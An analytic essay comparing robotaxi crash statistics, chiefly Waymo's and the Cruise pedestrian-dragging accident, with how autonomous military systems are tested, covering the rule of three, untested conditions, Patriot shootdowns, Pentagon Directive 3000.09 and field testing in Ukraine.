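The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, has made an independent comparison. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. Companies then had to report almost any contact, even a scraped undercarriage, so the researchers read each incident's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They removed duplicates and incidents that did not qualify, which left 736 crashes across all operators. They judged that only 22% of these would have been reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of those, in about 50 million miles.

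| Comparison | Crashes counted | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | Crashes that people would report to the police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | Injury crashes | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |

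The 95% figure is based on about three serious crashes, compared with about 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. The true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%, allowing for chance in such a small number of crashes.

The judgements about police reports are subjective, which Teoh and colleagues call perhaps the chief limitation of their study. However, only very large errors would reverse the result. Waymo's cars would have had about 203 such crashes at the human rate, so the researchers would need to have wrongly excluded about 139 for the two rates to be equal.

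### How far the human benchmark can be trusted

The human benchmark adds more uncertainty to the comparison than Waymo's crash count does. Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes raises its estimate by about 47%, which explains only a small part of the gap. Much of the rest may come from geography, because Waymo weights its benchmark towards the busy streets where its cars drive, while the IIHS figure covers a wider urban area that includes Oakland.

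Waymo's method is probably closer to a like-for-like comparison, since dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, but the lower IIHS benchmark is a useful check. Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 90% below its own benchmark and 47% below the IIHS one. The IIHS comparison is harsh on Waymo because it includes minor injuries that a human driver might never have reported. Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes under either benchmark, but their advantage is much smaller under the IIHS one.

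Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports some critics' objection that the human average includes old cars, so the comparison may mainly show the value of modern safety equipment such as automatic emergency braking. An analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo, helps to answer this objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general, and 86% and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars. These figures imply that drivers of the latest cars had about 14% fewer property-damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than drivers in general, so newer equipment accounts for a small part of Waymo's advantage.

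The human average also includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues consider this a fair measure of how people actually drive, but not of how well a person could drive. Removing drunk drivers from the benchmark would require a good local estimate of how many miles they drive, which nobody has.

Robotaxis often travel empty, which reduces the number of people who can be hurt. In 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, the Waymo car had nobody in it. This makes the injury figures look better, but it doesn't explain the 68% reduction in crashes of all severities. Neither comparison adjusts for the time of day. Crash rates are generally higher at night, so if Waymo's cars drive more at night than people do, that omission makes Waymo's record look worse than it should.

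The IIHS result also varied between cities. Compared with the human rate, Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and about the same in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as saying the cars were safer "on a limited scale". He also warned that the federal reporting system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

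There is now strong evidence that Waymo's service crashes less often than human drivers on the streets where it operates. The evidence for other companies is much weaker because they do not publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Clubic notes that Waymo has driven too few miles for a separate comparison of fatal crashes.

### What causes the remaining crashes

Cummings takes a less favourable view of robotaxis, based on the kinds of crash they have. She sorts their 2023 crashes in California into four categories. Half are possible false detections, where a car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there and the driver behind runs into it. In another 33%, the car responded badly to someone else's unexpected action, such as a truck backing up. Missed detections account for 10%. In the remaining 7%, the car sensed its surroundings correctly but chose a bad plan, for instance when passing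 a cyclist.

She compares the 50% with human drivers, who are struck from behind in only about 30% of their crashes. But these are shares of all crashes, and a category's share can grow just because other kinds of crash have become rarer. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a comparison of crash types across all US driverless operators, similarly notes that a crash type's share falls if its rate falls by more than the total. The types that fall by less then make up a larger share.

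This effect can be large, as in Waymo's injury data. Rear-end crashes make up about 48% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with 17% in the human benchmark. But Waymo's cars had fewer of them, with 88 compared to the roughly 169 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. Their share is higher mostly because Waymo's cars had far fewer intersection crashes, with 15 compared to 404 for human drivers.

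Teoh and colleagues looked separately at cars struck from behind in two-vehicle crashes. Waymo's rate was 40% lower than the human rate, but that estimate is based on only 13 crashes, and the margin of error runs from 65% lower to 3% higher. The data suggest that robotaxis are not hit from behind more often than other cars, but the rates could be about the same.

Other drivers may also hit a robotaxi that has stopped for a good reason. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes four crashes in which another driver rear-ended a car that was stopped or nearly stopped at a right turn, waiting for crossing traffic. In another case, the Waymo car was driving steadily at the speed limit and the car that hit it was going 23 mph faster. A rear-end crash is therefore weak evidence of a false detection, though the company's account of a few early crashes doesn't show how common false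 detections were in 2023. To tell whether a false detection led to a crash, investigators would have to compare what the software detected when the car braked with what was on the road.

False detections could be a serious problem in weapons even if they cause few injuries on the road. A taxi that detects an imaginary obstacle brakes, usually with no further consequence, but a weapon that detects an imaginary launcher may fire at whatever is there. The category of unexpected actions is also a concern for military use, since an opponent has every reason to act unexpectedly.

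### How much remote staff contribute

Cummings argues that no company operates a true self-driving car, because they all rely on remote staff who interpret scenes for the car or take control of it. She calls this "human-assisted driving" and concludes that claims of AI driving better than people are false.

The crash comparisons measure a whole service, including the car, its map and its remote staff, so human help does not undermine the finding that the service crashes less. But because of that help, the figures can't show how well the software would do alone. A passenger in Phoenix only needs to know how the whole service performs, but a commander who expects jamming needs to know how the software performs without help.

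Remote staff are too slow to prevent most sudden collisions. A car at 25 mph travels about 56 metres in the five seconds a person might need to connect to it and look at its video. The software therefore has to handle emergencies itself, and people help mainly with slower problems, such as a blocked street. Remote staff can also cause errors. According to Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones*, a Waymo operator told a car to turn left when the traffic light looked yellow in the video, but the light had already turned red. Some of Waymo's remote assistants work in the Philippines, and Cummings recommends moving them closer.

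Rare help can still make a large difference to a crash rate. Suppose a car asks for help once every 1,000 miles, and the help prevents an injury crash in one request out of 1,000. Without help, there would be one more injury crash per million miles, and Waymo's rate would rise from 0.67 to 1.67, which is still less than half its human benchmark but two and a half times the published rate. The real effect could be much smaller or larger. Estimating it would require the number of requests and an estimate of what each car would have done without an answer, and the crash comparisons include neither.

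### The Cruise accident

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a self-driving taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a woman in San Francisco. Koopman reconstructed the accident from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. The taxi and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light as the woman crossed the street ahead of them against the signal.

| Seconds from the taxi's impact | What happened |
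|---|---|
| 7.7 before | The software predicts that the woman will cross the taxi's lane. The taxi keeps accelerating. |
| 5.3 before | She leaves the taxi's lane and enters the Nissan's. |
| 4.7 before | She stops there, because oncoming traffic blocks her way. |
| 2.9 before | The Nissan hits her. |
| 0.78 before | She enters the taxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it. |
| 0.25 before | The software sends commands to steer and brake. |
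| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph. |
| 1.78 after | The taxi stops with the woman underneath. |
| 1.83 after | It moves off again to pull over. |
| 8.8 after | It comes to its final stop, having dragged her about 20 feet. |

The taxi could have avoided her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. It began an emergency stop but had slowed by only half a mile per hour when it hit her.

Koopman's timeline doesn't support Cummings's claim that the car predicted the collision at least seven seconds ahead and sped up anyway. At 7.7 seconds before impact, the software predicted only that the woman would cross the taxi's lane and leave it before the taxi arrived, and she did leave the lane. About three seconds later, the predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the software did not account for collisions between other road users. It predicted an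 imminent collision of its own only 0.41 seconds before impact. The difference matters to an engineer because the remedy for failing to act on a correct warning is to make the software act on warnings, whereas here the software failed to predict what was about to happen.

The software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi began to pull over, as it was designed to do in such cases. An error in its map contributed to the decision to move. The car's body blocked the lidar's view of the woman. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The taxi might have dragged her as far as 100 feet if it had not detected that a wheel was slipping.

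The technical investigators found no hardware or software that failed to work as designed, but the design had no adequate response to a person under the car. Remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds and could see what had happened, but by then the taxi was moving. Koopman argues that a car that has probably just hit a pedestrian should need a remote worker's permission before it moves again. This would have worked in San Francisco that night, but it depends on a data link.

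Cruise did not volunteer to regulators that its car had dragged the woman. It later suspended its public service for a long period, replaced many of its leaders and cut 24% of its workforce. One accident could have these consequences because investigators could use video and sensor logs to reconstruct events to within a fraction of a second. Investigators of a drone strike rarely have such complete records.

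### A failure that crash statistics did not count

Waymo recalled its fleet's software in late 2025 because its cars kept driving around stopped school buses, according to Cummings. Passing a stopped school bus is illegal in the United States because children may be crossing the road. The error had injured nobody, so a comparison of injury crashes would not have revealed it.

A dangerous driving habit shows up in crash rates only when it causes a crash. If a car illegally passes 1,000 stopped school buses and a child steps out in front of one, the error may appear once in the injury figures, or not at all if the car brakes in time. Somebody therefore has to watch for the illegal manoeuvre itself. In a city, parents, bus drivers and the police can all report it, but if a drone flies too close to a protected building without hitting it, there may be no witness who knows the rule and can tell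 the operator.

Because Waymo's cars shared software, every car could make the mistake that led to the recall, but one correction could also reach them all. A military force's machines could share a mistake in the same way, but the force might have to wait for each machine to come back into contact before it could install the correction.

Cummings argues that developers expected missed detections and bad plans before they put cars on public roads, but that false detections and trouble with other people's unexpected actions emerged only once the cars were in service. The Cruise accident fits this description well. Developers can also expect a kind of failure without foreseeing every case of it. The school-bus problem, for example, was a bad plan, and it still reached the public.

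### When a city becomes less permissive

A robotaxi can lose some of the conditions it depends on without leaving its service area. Before the pedestrian accident, San Francisco officials had clashed with Cruise because its cars blocked roads and interfered with emergency crews. At the scene of a fire, hoses may lie across the street, and a firefighter's hand signals may override the traffic lights. The car's map is then partly wrong, and the car can no longer use the usual traffic rules to predict what people will do.

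Waymo faced a change of this kind in May 2026, when it paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handled construction sites. Roadworks make a map out of date and may send traffic across the old lane markings. *Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that federal data showed no incidents in Phoenix related to freeway construction, so Waymo acted there without a crash to prompt it. It could keep its cars on surface streets while engineers worked on the problem, but a unit whose supply route runs through a shelled town may have no other route.

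A power cut can affect all the cars in a city at once. Axios cites a recent one in San Francisco as a sign that robotaxis are poorly prepared for emergencies. The article does not describe what the cars did, but a power cut could overwhelm the remote assistants who help them. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars, and each normally needs one minute of help every two hours. On average, about eight assistants will be busy. If the traffic lights go dark and each car needs a minute of help every three minutes, the company will need more than 300 assistants. Most cars would have to wait, perhaps in the middle of a junction, and would block other cars. The phone network may also fail, which would cut some cars off from help entirely.

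A taxi that sits in a junction for an hour has failed at its task, but if every car behaved cautiously and hit nothing throughout the power cut, the crash rate would not change. Infobae reports Koopman's criticism that company safety dashboards can serve as publicity and play down rare situations, embarrassing traffic jams and minor incidents. An operator who wants a reliability figure would need to count both crashes and trips the cars could not finish.

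Nobody is trying to defeat the cars in a power cut, but it is easy to obstruct a robotaxi deliberately because it will stop for a person who stands in front of it. Designers accept this weakness because few people exploit it and the police can remove those who do. On a battlefield, the same caution would let an opponent stop a vehicle where he wanted it.

### Robotaxis and battlefield systems side by side

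The differences in the table are typical, and a particular army or city may not fit them.

| | Robotaxi in a city | System on a battlefield |
|---|---|---|
| Maps | Detailed, and made before service begins | Often coarse or old, and fighting changes the ground |
| Opponent | Occasional obstruction, usually improvised | Trained people who study the system and adapt to it |
| Remote help | Usually available, with some delay | Jamming may remove it when the system most needs it |
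| Safe stop | Usually possible, though it can block traffic or go wrong | May expose the machine to fire or capture |
| Data volume | Hundreds of millions of driverless miles from one company | Few recent, labelled examples from the front |
| Known outcomes | Recordings, police reports and insurance claims | Often unobserved or disputed |
| Cost of error | Injury or death, damage, and loss of the right to operate | A failed mission, a lost machine, or the deaths of friendly troops or civilians |

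The conditions in these rows depend on each other. For example, good maps and remote help make it easier to stop safely, and known outcomes make the miles driven useful as training data. An opponent can damage several conditions at once, so a military system that lacks three of them may be worse off than separate estimates for each would suggest.

### Where the comparison is too pessimistic or too optimistic

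Some military tasks are easier than driving a taxi. Monkhouse, chief engineer for functional safety at the vehicle-engineering company HORIBA MIRA, argues in *Automotive and defence can learn from each other* that military vehicles may face hostile action but typically move in a simpler basic environment than a city full of cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Anderson takes nearly the opposite view and writes that military vehicles face all the technological challenges of civilian ones and more.

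Anderson's "all" is too strong for a supply truck on a desert track, which will meet few cyclists. Monkhouse's argument is weaker for fighting in a town, where a vehicle may face frightened civilians and rubble as well as an enemy. Neither offers measurements. A trial could settle part of the disagreement for a given vehicle by counting how many people and other vehicles come near it in an hour and how often the software mispredicts their movements.

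The air is an even simpler environment for much of a flight. A drone 100 metres above open country has no lanes to follow and meets very few obstacles, so it can navigate safely with software that would be unsafe in a car. This advantage shrinks when the drone descends among trees and power lines, and it does not help the drone identify whether a truck below is military.

Military users have usually had extensive training, as Monkhouse points out, whereas anyone can ride in a robotaxi. A crew can learn that its detector is poor in snow and allow for that. But training works best when there is time to think, and she notes that a military vehicle may have to make split-second decisions, while civilian traffic rules emphasize taking enough time to decide safely.

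Armed forces can also accept losing some machines. If a drone reaches its target in 40% of attempts, an operator needs 2.5 drones per target on average, which may be good value if they are cheap. Nobody would use a taxi that completed only 40% of its trips. A low price makes up for drones that crash or miss harmlessly, but it doesn't make the error less serious if one drone in 100 hits an ambulance.

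In other ways, the robotaxi record makes battlefield reliability look easier to achieve than it is. A car often only has to detect that something is in its way. By the time the Cruise taxi braked, it was no longer tracking the pedestrian as a person. Its software reacted to what it had logged as "occupied space", which was enough to trigger an emergency stop, although too late. A weapon has to identify the object, so it cannot fall back on this cruder but more dependable kind of detection. Hundreds of millions of miles with few truck collisions are therefore poor evidence that software can tell an army truck from a civilian one.

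Waymo's record does show that a system can stay reliable when it moves from one city to another. Its injury-crash rate ranges only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, even though the five areas have different roads and drivers. But all five are American cities with little snow, where Waymo could prepare before carrying passengers. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other companies, or even to the cities Waymo enters next.

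## What testing before deployment can and cannot establish

Waymo's crash record comes from cars that already carry passengers. A buyer deciding whether to field a new system has only its trial results, and trials without a failure can mislead. For example, a drone that fails on average once in 500 flights has a better than even chance of completing 300 test flights without a failure.

### The rule of three

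Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials all succeed is then (1 − p)^n. To find out how large p could be, engineers look for the value that would make a clean run implausible, and they usually draw the line at 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3, and

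p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, n trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A claim of "under 1%" therefore takes 300 clean trials, and "under 0.1%" takes 3,000. The 95% describes the reliability of the method, in that a system that really fails 1% of the time would get through 300 trials only about once in 20 attempts, so a buyer who insists on 300 clean trials will rarely accept such a system by mistake.

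If one flight fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n. With one failure in 300 flights, the team can claim only that the rate is under 1.6%, and it would need about 475 flights in total, with no further failures, to get back to 1%. Fixing the fault does not justify dropping the failure and keeping the clean flights, because the fix changes the system and the clean flights also tested the old version.

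### Robotaxi mileage since 2016

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this arithmetic to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report. The death rate on American roads was about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (three divided by that rate) without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that it was no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years.

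Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles now almost equal that distance, but the distance alone does not answer Kalra and Paddock's question. If a fleet has one fatal crash on the way, the distance it needs rises to about 435 million miles. The national death rate also includes rural roads and freeways, where Waymo has driven little or not at all for most of its history. Waymo also changed its software repeatedly over those miles, so applying them to the newest version requires assuming that no update made the cars more dangerous.

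Most military reliability claims are more modest than "no deadlier than a human driver" and need far fewer trials. A force that can afford 300 flights of a cheap drone can support a claim of a failure rate under 1% in a few weeks. It is harder to show that those flights resemble operational use.

### What 300 clean trials leave out

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent. If a team makes its 300 flights on ten days, and the weather on each day determines whether the drone works, the team has in effect run only ten trials. Ten trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 26%, at 95% confidence.

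The rule also depends on testers recognising every failure. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding's study of how software contributes to military accidents, recounts that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly shown the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. The display did not show how fast altitude was changing, so operators had to compare successive readings in their heads. The system would have passed a test that scored only its altitude figures.

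Finally, the rule assumes that the trials sample the conditions of use. Let u be the share of field encounters that fall outside the tested conditions. The system might fail in all of them, so the most that n clean trials can guarantee is

field failure rate ≤ (1 − u) × 3/n + u

If u is 20%, 300 clean trials guarantee a failure rate under 0.8 × 1% + 20%, or 20.8%.

| Clean trials | Field encounters outside the tested conditions | Guaranteed failure rate |
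|---|---|---|
| 300 | 20% | under 20.8% |
| 3,000 | 20% | under 20.1% |
| 30,000 | 20% | just over 20% |
| 300, in wider conditions | 10% | under 10.9% |
| 300, in wider conditions | 1% | under 2.0% |

Spreading the original 300 trials over more of the conditions found in the field, in the proportions in which they occur there, adds nearly 19 percentage points, compared with less than one from running a hundred times as many trials of the same kind.

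The limit is deliberately pessimistic because it counts every encounter in untested conditions as a failure. A drone that has never flown in drizzle will probably not fail every time it rains, and engineers may have good reasons to expect it to work. Those reasons come from their knowledge of the drone, so the engineers should report them separately from the trial results. They also have to estimate u, the share of encounters in untested conditions, which an opponent can raise. If he can move 60% of encounters into such conditions, the limit rises to 60.4%. His ability to influence the conditions is also why worst-case error matters more than average error against him.

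In *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a US Naval Postgraduate School report, Kroll and Berzins (2022) argue that u can never reach zero in the physical world, because no practical dataset covers an unlimited range of events. This argument holds, but their conclusion that field performance is "necessarily lower" than test estimates is too strong, since a drone tested under heavy jamming may perform better in the field when there is less jamming.

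Testers normally compare ordinary software with a written specification. For a trained model, the training data take the place of the specification, and a test set that developers collected in the same way is likely to have the same gaps.

Engineers can partly address this problem by testing limits instead of individual decisions. They might show that a drone can do no harm inside a certain area, then use geofencing to keep it there whatever its model outputs. Many questions about the model then no longer need answers, but the geofence protects people only while the drone's location data is accurate. Kroll and Berzins warn that even strong guarantees of this kind rest on assumptions that are hard to check.

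### Four kinds of trial

Developers can widen the tested conditions in several ways, which differ in what they can discover.

| Kind of trial | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Errors in rare or dangerous scenes, over millions of repeatable runs | Anything the programmers left out | Building the simulator and checking it against reality |
| Instrumented range | How real sensors, radios and engines behave, with exact records | Surprise, clutter and threats the range cannot imitate | Equipment, staff and range time for each trial |
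| Exercise with an opposing force | Tactics the developers had not thought of | Real danger, the enemy's secret equipment and rare failures | Many people for days or weeks |
| Limited combat use | The actual opponent and conditions | Failures that nobody observes or survives | Lives, equipment and secrets |

A million simulator runs without a failure put the failure rate below three in a million in the simulator, but they don't establish the rate in real operations. Writing from the US Joint Staff, Hall (2017) said in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* that operators find it increasingly hard to predict how a system will perform against an adaptive adversary, and recommended more simulation and experimentation. Simulation can help find weaknesses, but it is much less useful for proving that none remain, because a simulated enemy can use only the tactics that somebody programmed or that a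 search program finds within the simulator's rules.

Range tests can check the simulator as well as the machine. Suppose the simulator predicts that a drone will reach its target in 95% of flights against a certain jammer, but the drone does so in only 70% of flights on the range. The team then has reason to distrust the simulator's other predictions about jamming, including those too dangerous or expensive to check.

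Test ranges have their own artificial features. Ding writes that in tests of Aegis, threats could come only from a predictable area, and crews could tell an event was about to begin when aircraft left the test zone. They could therefore roughly predict the threat's timing, direction and type. Such a test measures how well a forewarned crew performs. Ding also cites research showing that missile defences need very different software settings for field tests and for real use, which would mean that the tested system differs somewhat from the one used in combat.

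An opposing force can restore some of the surprise, as the Marines with the cardboard box did in DARPA's trial. But exercises are too short to measure rare failures, so it makes sense to have people look for a weakness first, then use a range or simulator to measure how often it causes a failure.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system had been in service for years when the Iraq war began in 2003. On 23 March, a Patriot missile shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile that destroyed the battery but caused no casualties. About a week later, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18C and killed the pilot.

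Ding counts these three incidents against 12 Patriot engagements in the war, a rate of 25%. With so few engagements, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 57%. Engineers wrote the rules Patriot used to tell aircraft from missiles, so the case is evidence about testing in general, not about the particular weaknesses of trained models.

Some of the Patriot's failures came from conditions that testing had not reproduced. When several Patriot radars close together tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could create a false ballistic missile track. Testing one radar at a time would not have revealed these "ghost tracks", which Ding links to the loss of the F/A-18C.

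But testing had already revealed other faults, and the organisation failed to act on them. Patriot had difficulty telling friend from foe in training exercises. Operational testing showed that the system could mistake an aircraft for a missile homing in on its radar, yet nobody corrected the fault or taught operators about it. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the shootdowns in 2005 and was puzzled that the identification problem had never led to a robust fix.

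Ding's explanation is that the test results came too late. Raytheon, the main contractor, developed the software in a fixed sequence, from requirements through design to testing. Operators tried it near the end, when changing the basic design would have been slow and costly. Crews then had to make up for its weaknesses in combat, and the crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide whether to shoot.

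A Patriot failure in the 1991 Gulf War shows a different mistake. The system's software lost timing precision the longer it ran, and a Scud missile got through and killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for long periods without a restart. They knew what happened outside normal conditions but, in terms of the formula, badly underestimated u.

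Autonomous machines might each pass their own tests and still conflict when they operate together. *Lessons in Learning* (2025), a paper from the Washington research institute CNAS, describes a hypothetical case in which two armed drones from different manufacturers approach the same vehicle. One classifies it as an enemy tank and the other as a friendly personnel carrier, both with high confidence, and jamming prevents anyone from settling the disagreement. Testing every combination of machines quickly becomes impractical. Ten types make 45 pairs, and 300 trials of each pair would come to 13,500. CNAS recommends shared simulation tools alongside live testing, so that developers can look for conflicts before the machines are deployed together.

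### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires testing that gives "sufficient confidence" that weapons will function "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The directive's definition of failure includes failures caused by jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield, so a drone that hits the wrong vehicle because the enemy fooled it has still failed.

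The directive also addresses conditions that change after testing. The military services must watch for changes in the design or the surroundings that require more tests, and testers must confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the algorithms with new data. An autonomous weapon that needed approval from senior officials must go through the review again if the expected environment, targets or enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved.

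These requirements cover the right subjects, but the directive does not define "sufficient confidence" numerically. A senior official oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, so two programmes could both comply, one after 30 trials and the other after 3,000. Many weapons also go without senior review. For example, a drone that only follows a target its operator has picked counts as semi-autonomous, so it needs testing but not senior review. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for other weapons when there is an urgent military need, although the waiver provision contains no reference to the testing requirements.

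Outsiders can't easily judge how well the policy works because the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it has applied the directive to particular weapons (DefenseScoop, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026).

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no revised text appears to be public. The memorandum aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to the defense secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing.

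An annual review could improve reliability if it makes officials update the list of countermeasures a weapon must withstand. A shorter test period could reduce it if developers save time by dropping tests under unusual conditions, since these take the most effort to set up and dropping them would not worsen the results of the standard trials.

### Who is left to do the testing

The Pentagon's independent test office oversees standards for realistic testing and approves the test plans of major programmes. In May 2025 the Pentagon ordered cuts of nearly 74% to the office's staff and 80% to its budget, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The military services run most trials themselves, so the number of trials need not fall nearly as much. The cuts mainly remove people whose job is to tell a service when its tests are too easy. Cummings also reports that the government's workforce for testing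 AI has shrunk significantly.

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that six officials reported that their teams had identified risks in operational use. A careful team ought to find some risks, and the other four may simply have looked less hard. More worryingly, three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Without monitoring, nobody will notice that field conditions have moved away from the tested ones. Ten projects are too few to estimate a rate for all the Pentagon's AI projects, and some were at an early stage.

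The Pentagon office that teaches programmes about its responsible-AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and GAO thought the office was unlikely to fill the rest.

Responsibility for testing is also changing. A memorandum of 30 September 2026 set up Project Agincourt, a plan for a military command devoted to autonomous warfare. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that a small Pentagon office will design a buying process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. The office is expected to run tests during development, and a joint task force is expected to handle operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate bill would give a similar new command its own authority over operational tests.

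Testers who work beside the units that use the machines should know more about current jamming and decoys than a distant office does. But the task force would be responsible for both judging whether the machines are ready and fielding them, and a commander under pressure to deploy has a reason to accept an easy test. An outside reviewer could reduce that conflict of interest, which makes the cuts to the independent office more harmful.

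### Switchblade, Fire Scout and THAAD

The Carnegie Endowment reports that limits in the initial testing of Switchblade, a small American drone that explodes on its target, left it unprepared for electronic warfare in Ukraine, where it underperformed. Carnegie gives no hit rate or number of flights, so it is unclear how badly the drone underperformed.

The length of a test programme is a poor guide to the range of conditions it covers. The MQ-8C Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter for the US Navy, first flew about a year after Northrop Grumman won the contract in 2012. It then spent six years in development and assessment before the Navy cleared it for operations in 2019. A series of accidents still grounded the fleet for months in 2020, and the Navy decided in 2024 to give up the aircraft.

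THAAD, a missile-defence system, began flight tests in 1995 and failed repeatedly. Its manufacturer, Lockheed, blamed rushed development and poor quality control. The Army did not field it until 2008, and it failed further tests after software upgrades as late as 2020. These failures support the case for testing because they happened on a test range, and the later ones show why a new version needs its own trials.

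None of these cases isolates the effect of machine learning, because the cause in each could be the airframe, the radio or the rules in the software. The evidence for boats is thinner still. An executive at Blue Water Autonomy, which builds unmanned ships, told Carnegie that such vessels remain worse than people at detecting whales and dolphins because developers have too few examples to train on. A sea trial would not reveal this weakness if no whales or dolphins came near the vessel.

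### Test ranges or the front line

Cummings argues that simulation alone cannot make any AI trained on data ready for use. She wants countries to build physical test ranges and share the cost with each other and with companies. Her main evidence is the robotaxi failures that emerged only in service.

This is a good reason to distrust simulation, but it does not show that a test range would be enough. Those failures appeared among ordinary drivers doing things no engineer had arranged, and a range with hired drivers and planned manoeuvres might also have missed them. Her evidence supports exposing systems to real conditions, and for a weapon the most realistic conditions are in combat.

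Ukraine has gone furthest in speeding up testing and approval. According to Carnegie, testing and approving an unmanned system took one to two years on average before 2022 and now sometimes takes as little as two weeks. Speed can improve reliability when the opponent adapts, because a drone that spends a year in trials may be designed to resist jammers that the enemy has since replaced. The consequences of failure are also small. A Ukrainian soldier told Carnegie, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it."

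Whether a force can learn this way depends partly on how often it uses the system. By the rule of three, a force needs about 300 uses to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 1% of them. Units that fly hundreds of cheap drones a day will see such a fault almost at once. Patriot's 12 engagements in the 2003 war would have given only an 11% chance of seeing one.

Someone also has to notice the fault and be able to correct it. During the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, the US Air Force's flight-planning software loaded badly as the number of flights grew beyond what its developers had designed it for. Users could see the problem at once, and Ding describes how the team fixed it within 12 hours, using reports from the planners and trying each change on a separate copy first. A drone's operators get no such sign when it confuses two kinds of truck, particularly if its video cuts out before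 impact.

The harm each failure does matters as much as how often failures happen. A unit can safely learn from drones that miss without hurting anyone, but a drone that attacks friendly troops or a bus can kill people, and the unit may need many more such failures before it understands the cause. Carnegie accepts Ukraine's approach for cheap drones that people still operate, and rejects it for machines that would act alone. Ukraine's choices are consistent with that view, since it trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 even though autonomous equipment was becoming easier to get.

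## Recognising unfamiliar conditions and updating models in the field

A detector does not alert its operators when it confuses two kinds of truck, so engineers can add a runtime monitor, a program that checks the model's inputs or outputs for signs of trouble while the system is in use. If the monitor shows that conditions have changed, developers can retrain the model on images of the new conditions and send the updated model to the units that use it.

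### How a runtime monitor works

For each image from a drone's camera, the monitor calculates a score for how far the image, or the detector's response to it, is from the training data. If the score is below a threshold that engineers chose in advance, the system uses the detector's answer. Otherwise, it can abstain and fall back on a default, such as leaving the vehicle alone, or pass the image to a person.

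Out-of-distribution detection methods flag inputs unlike the training data. But models sometimes handle unfamiliar inputs correctly and make errors on familiar ones. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends judging a monitor by how many wrong answers it catches rather than how many unfamiliar inputs it flags.

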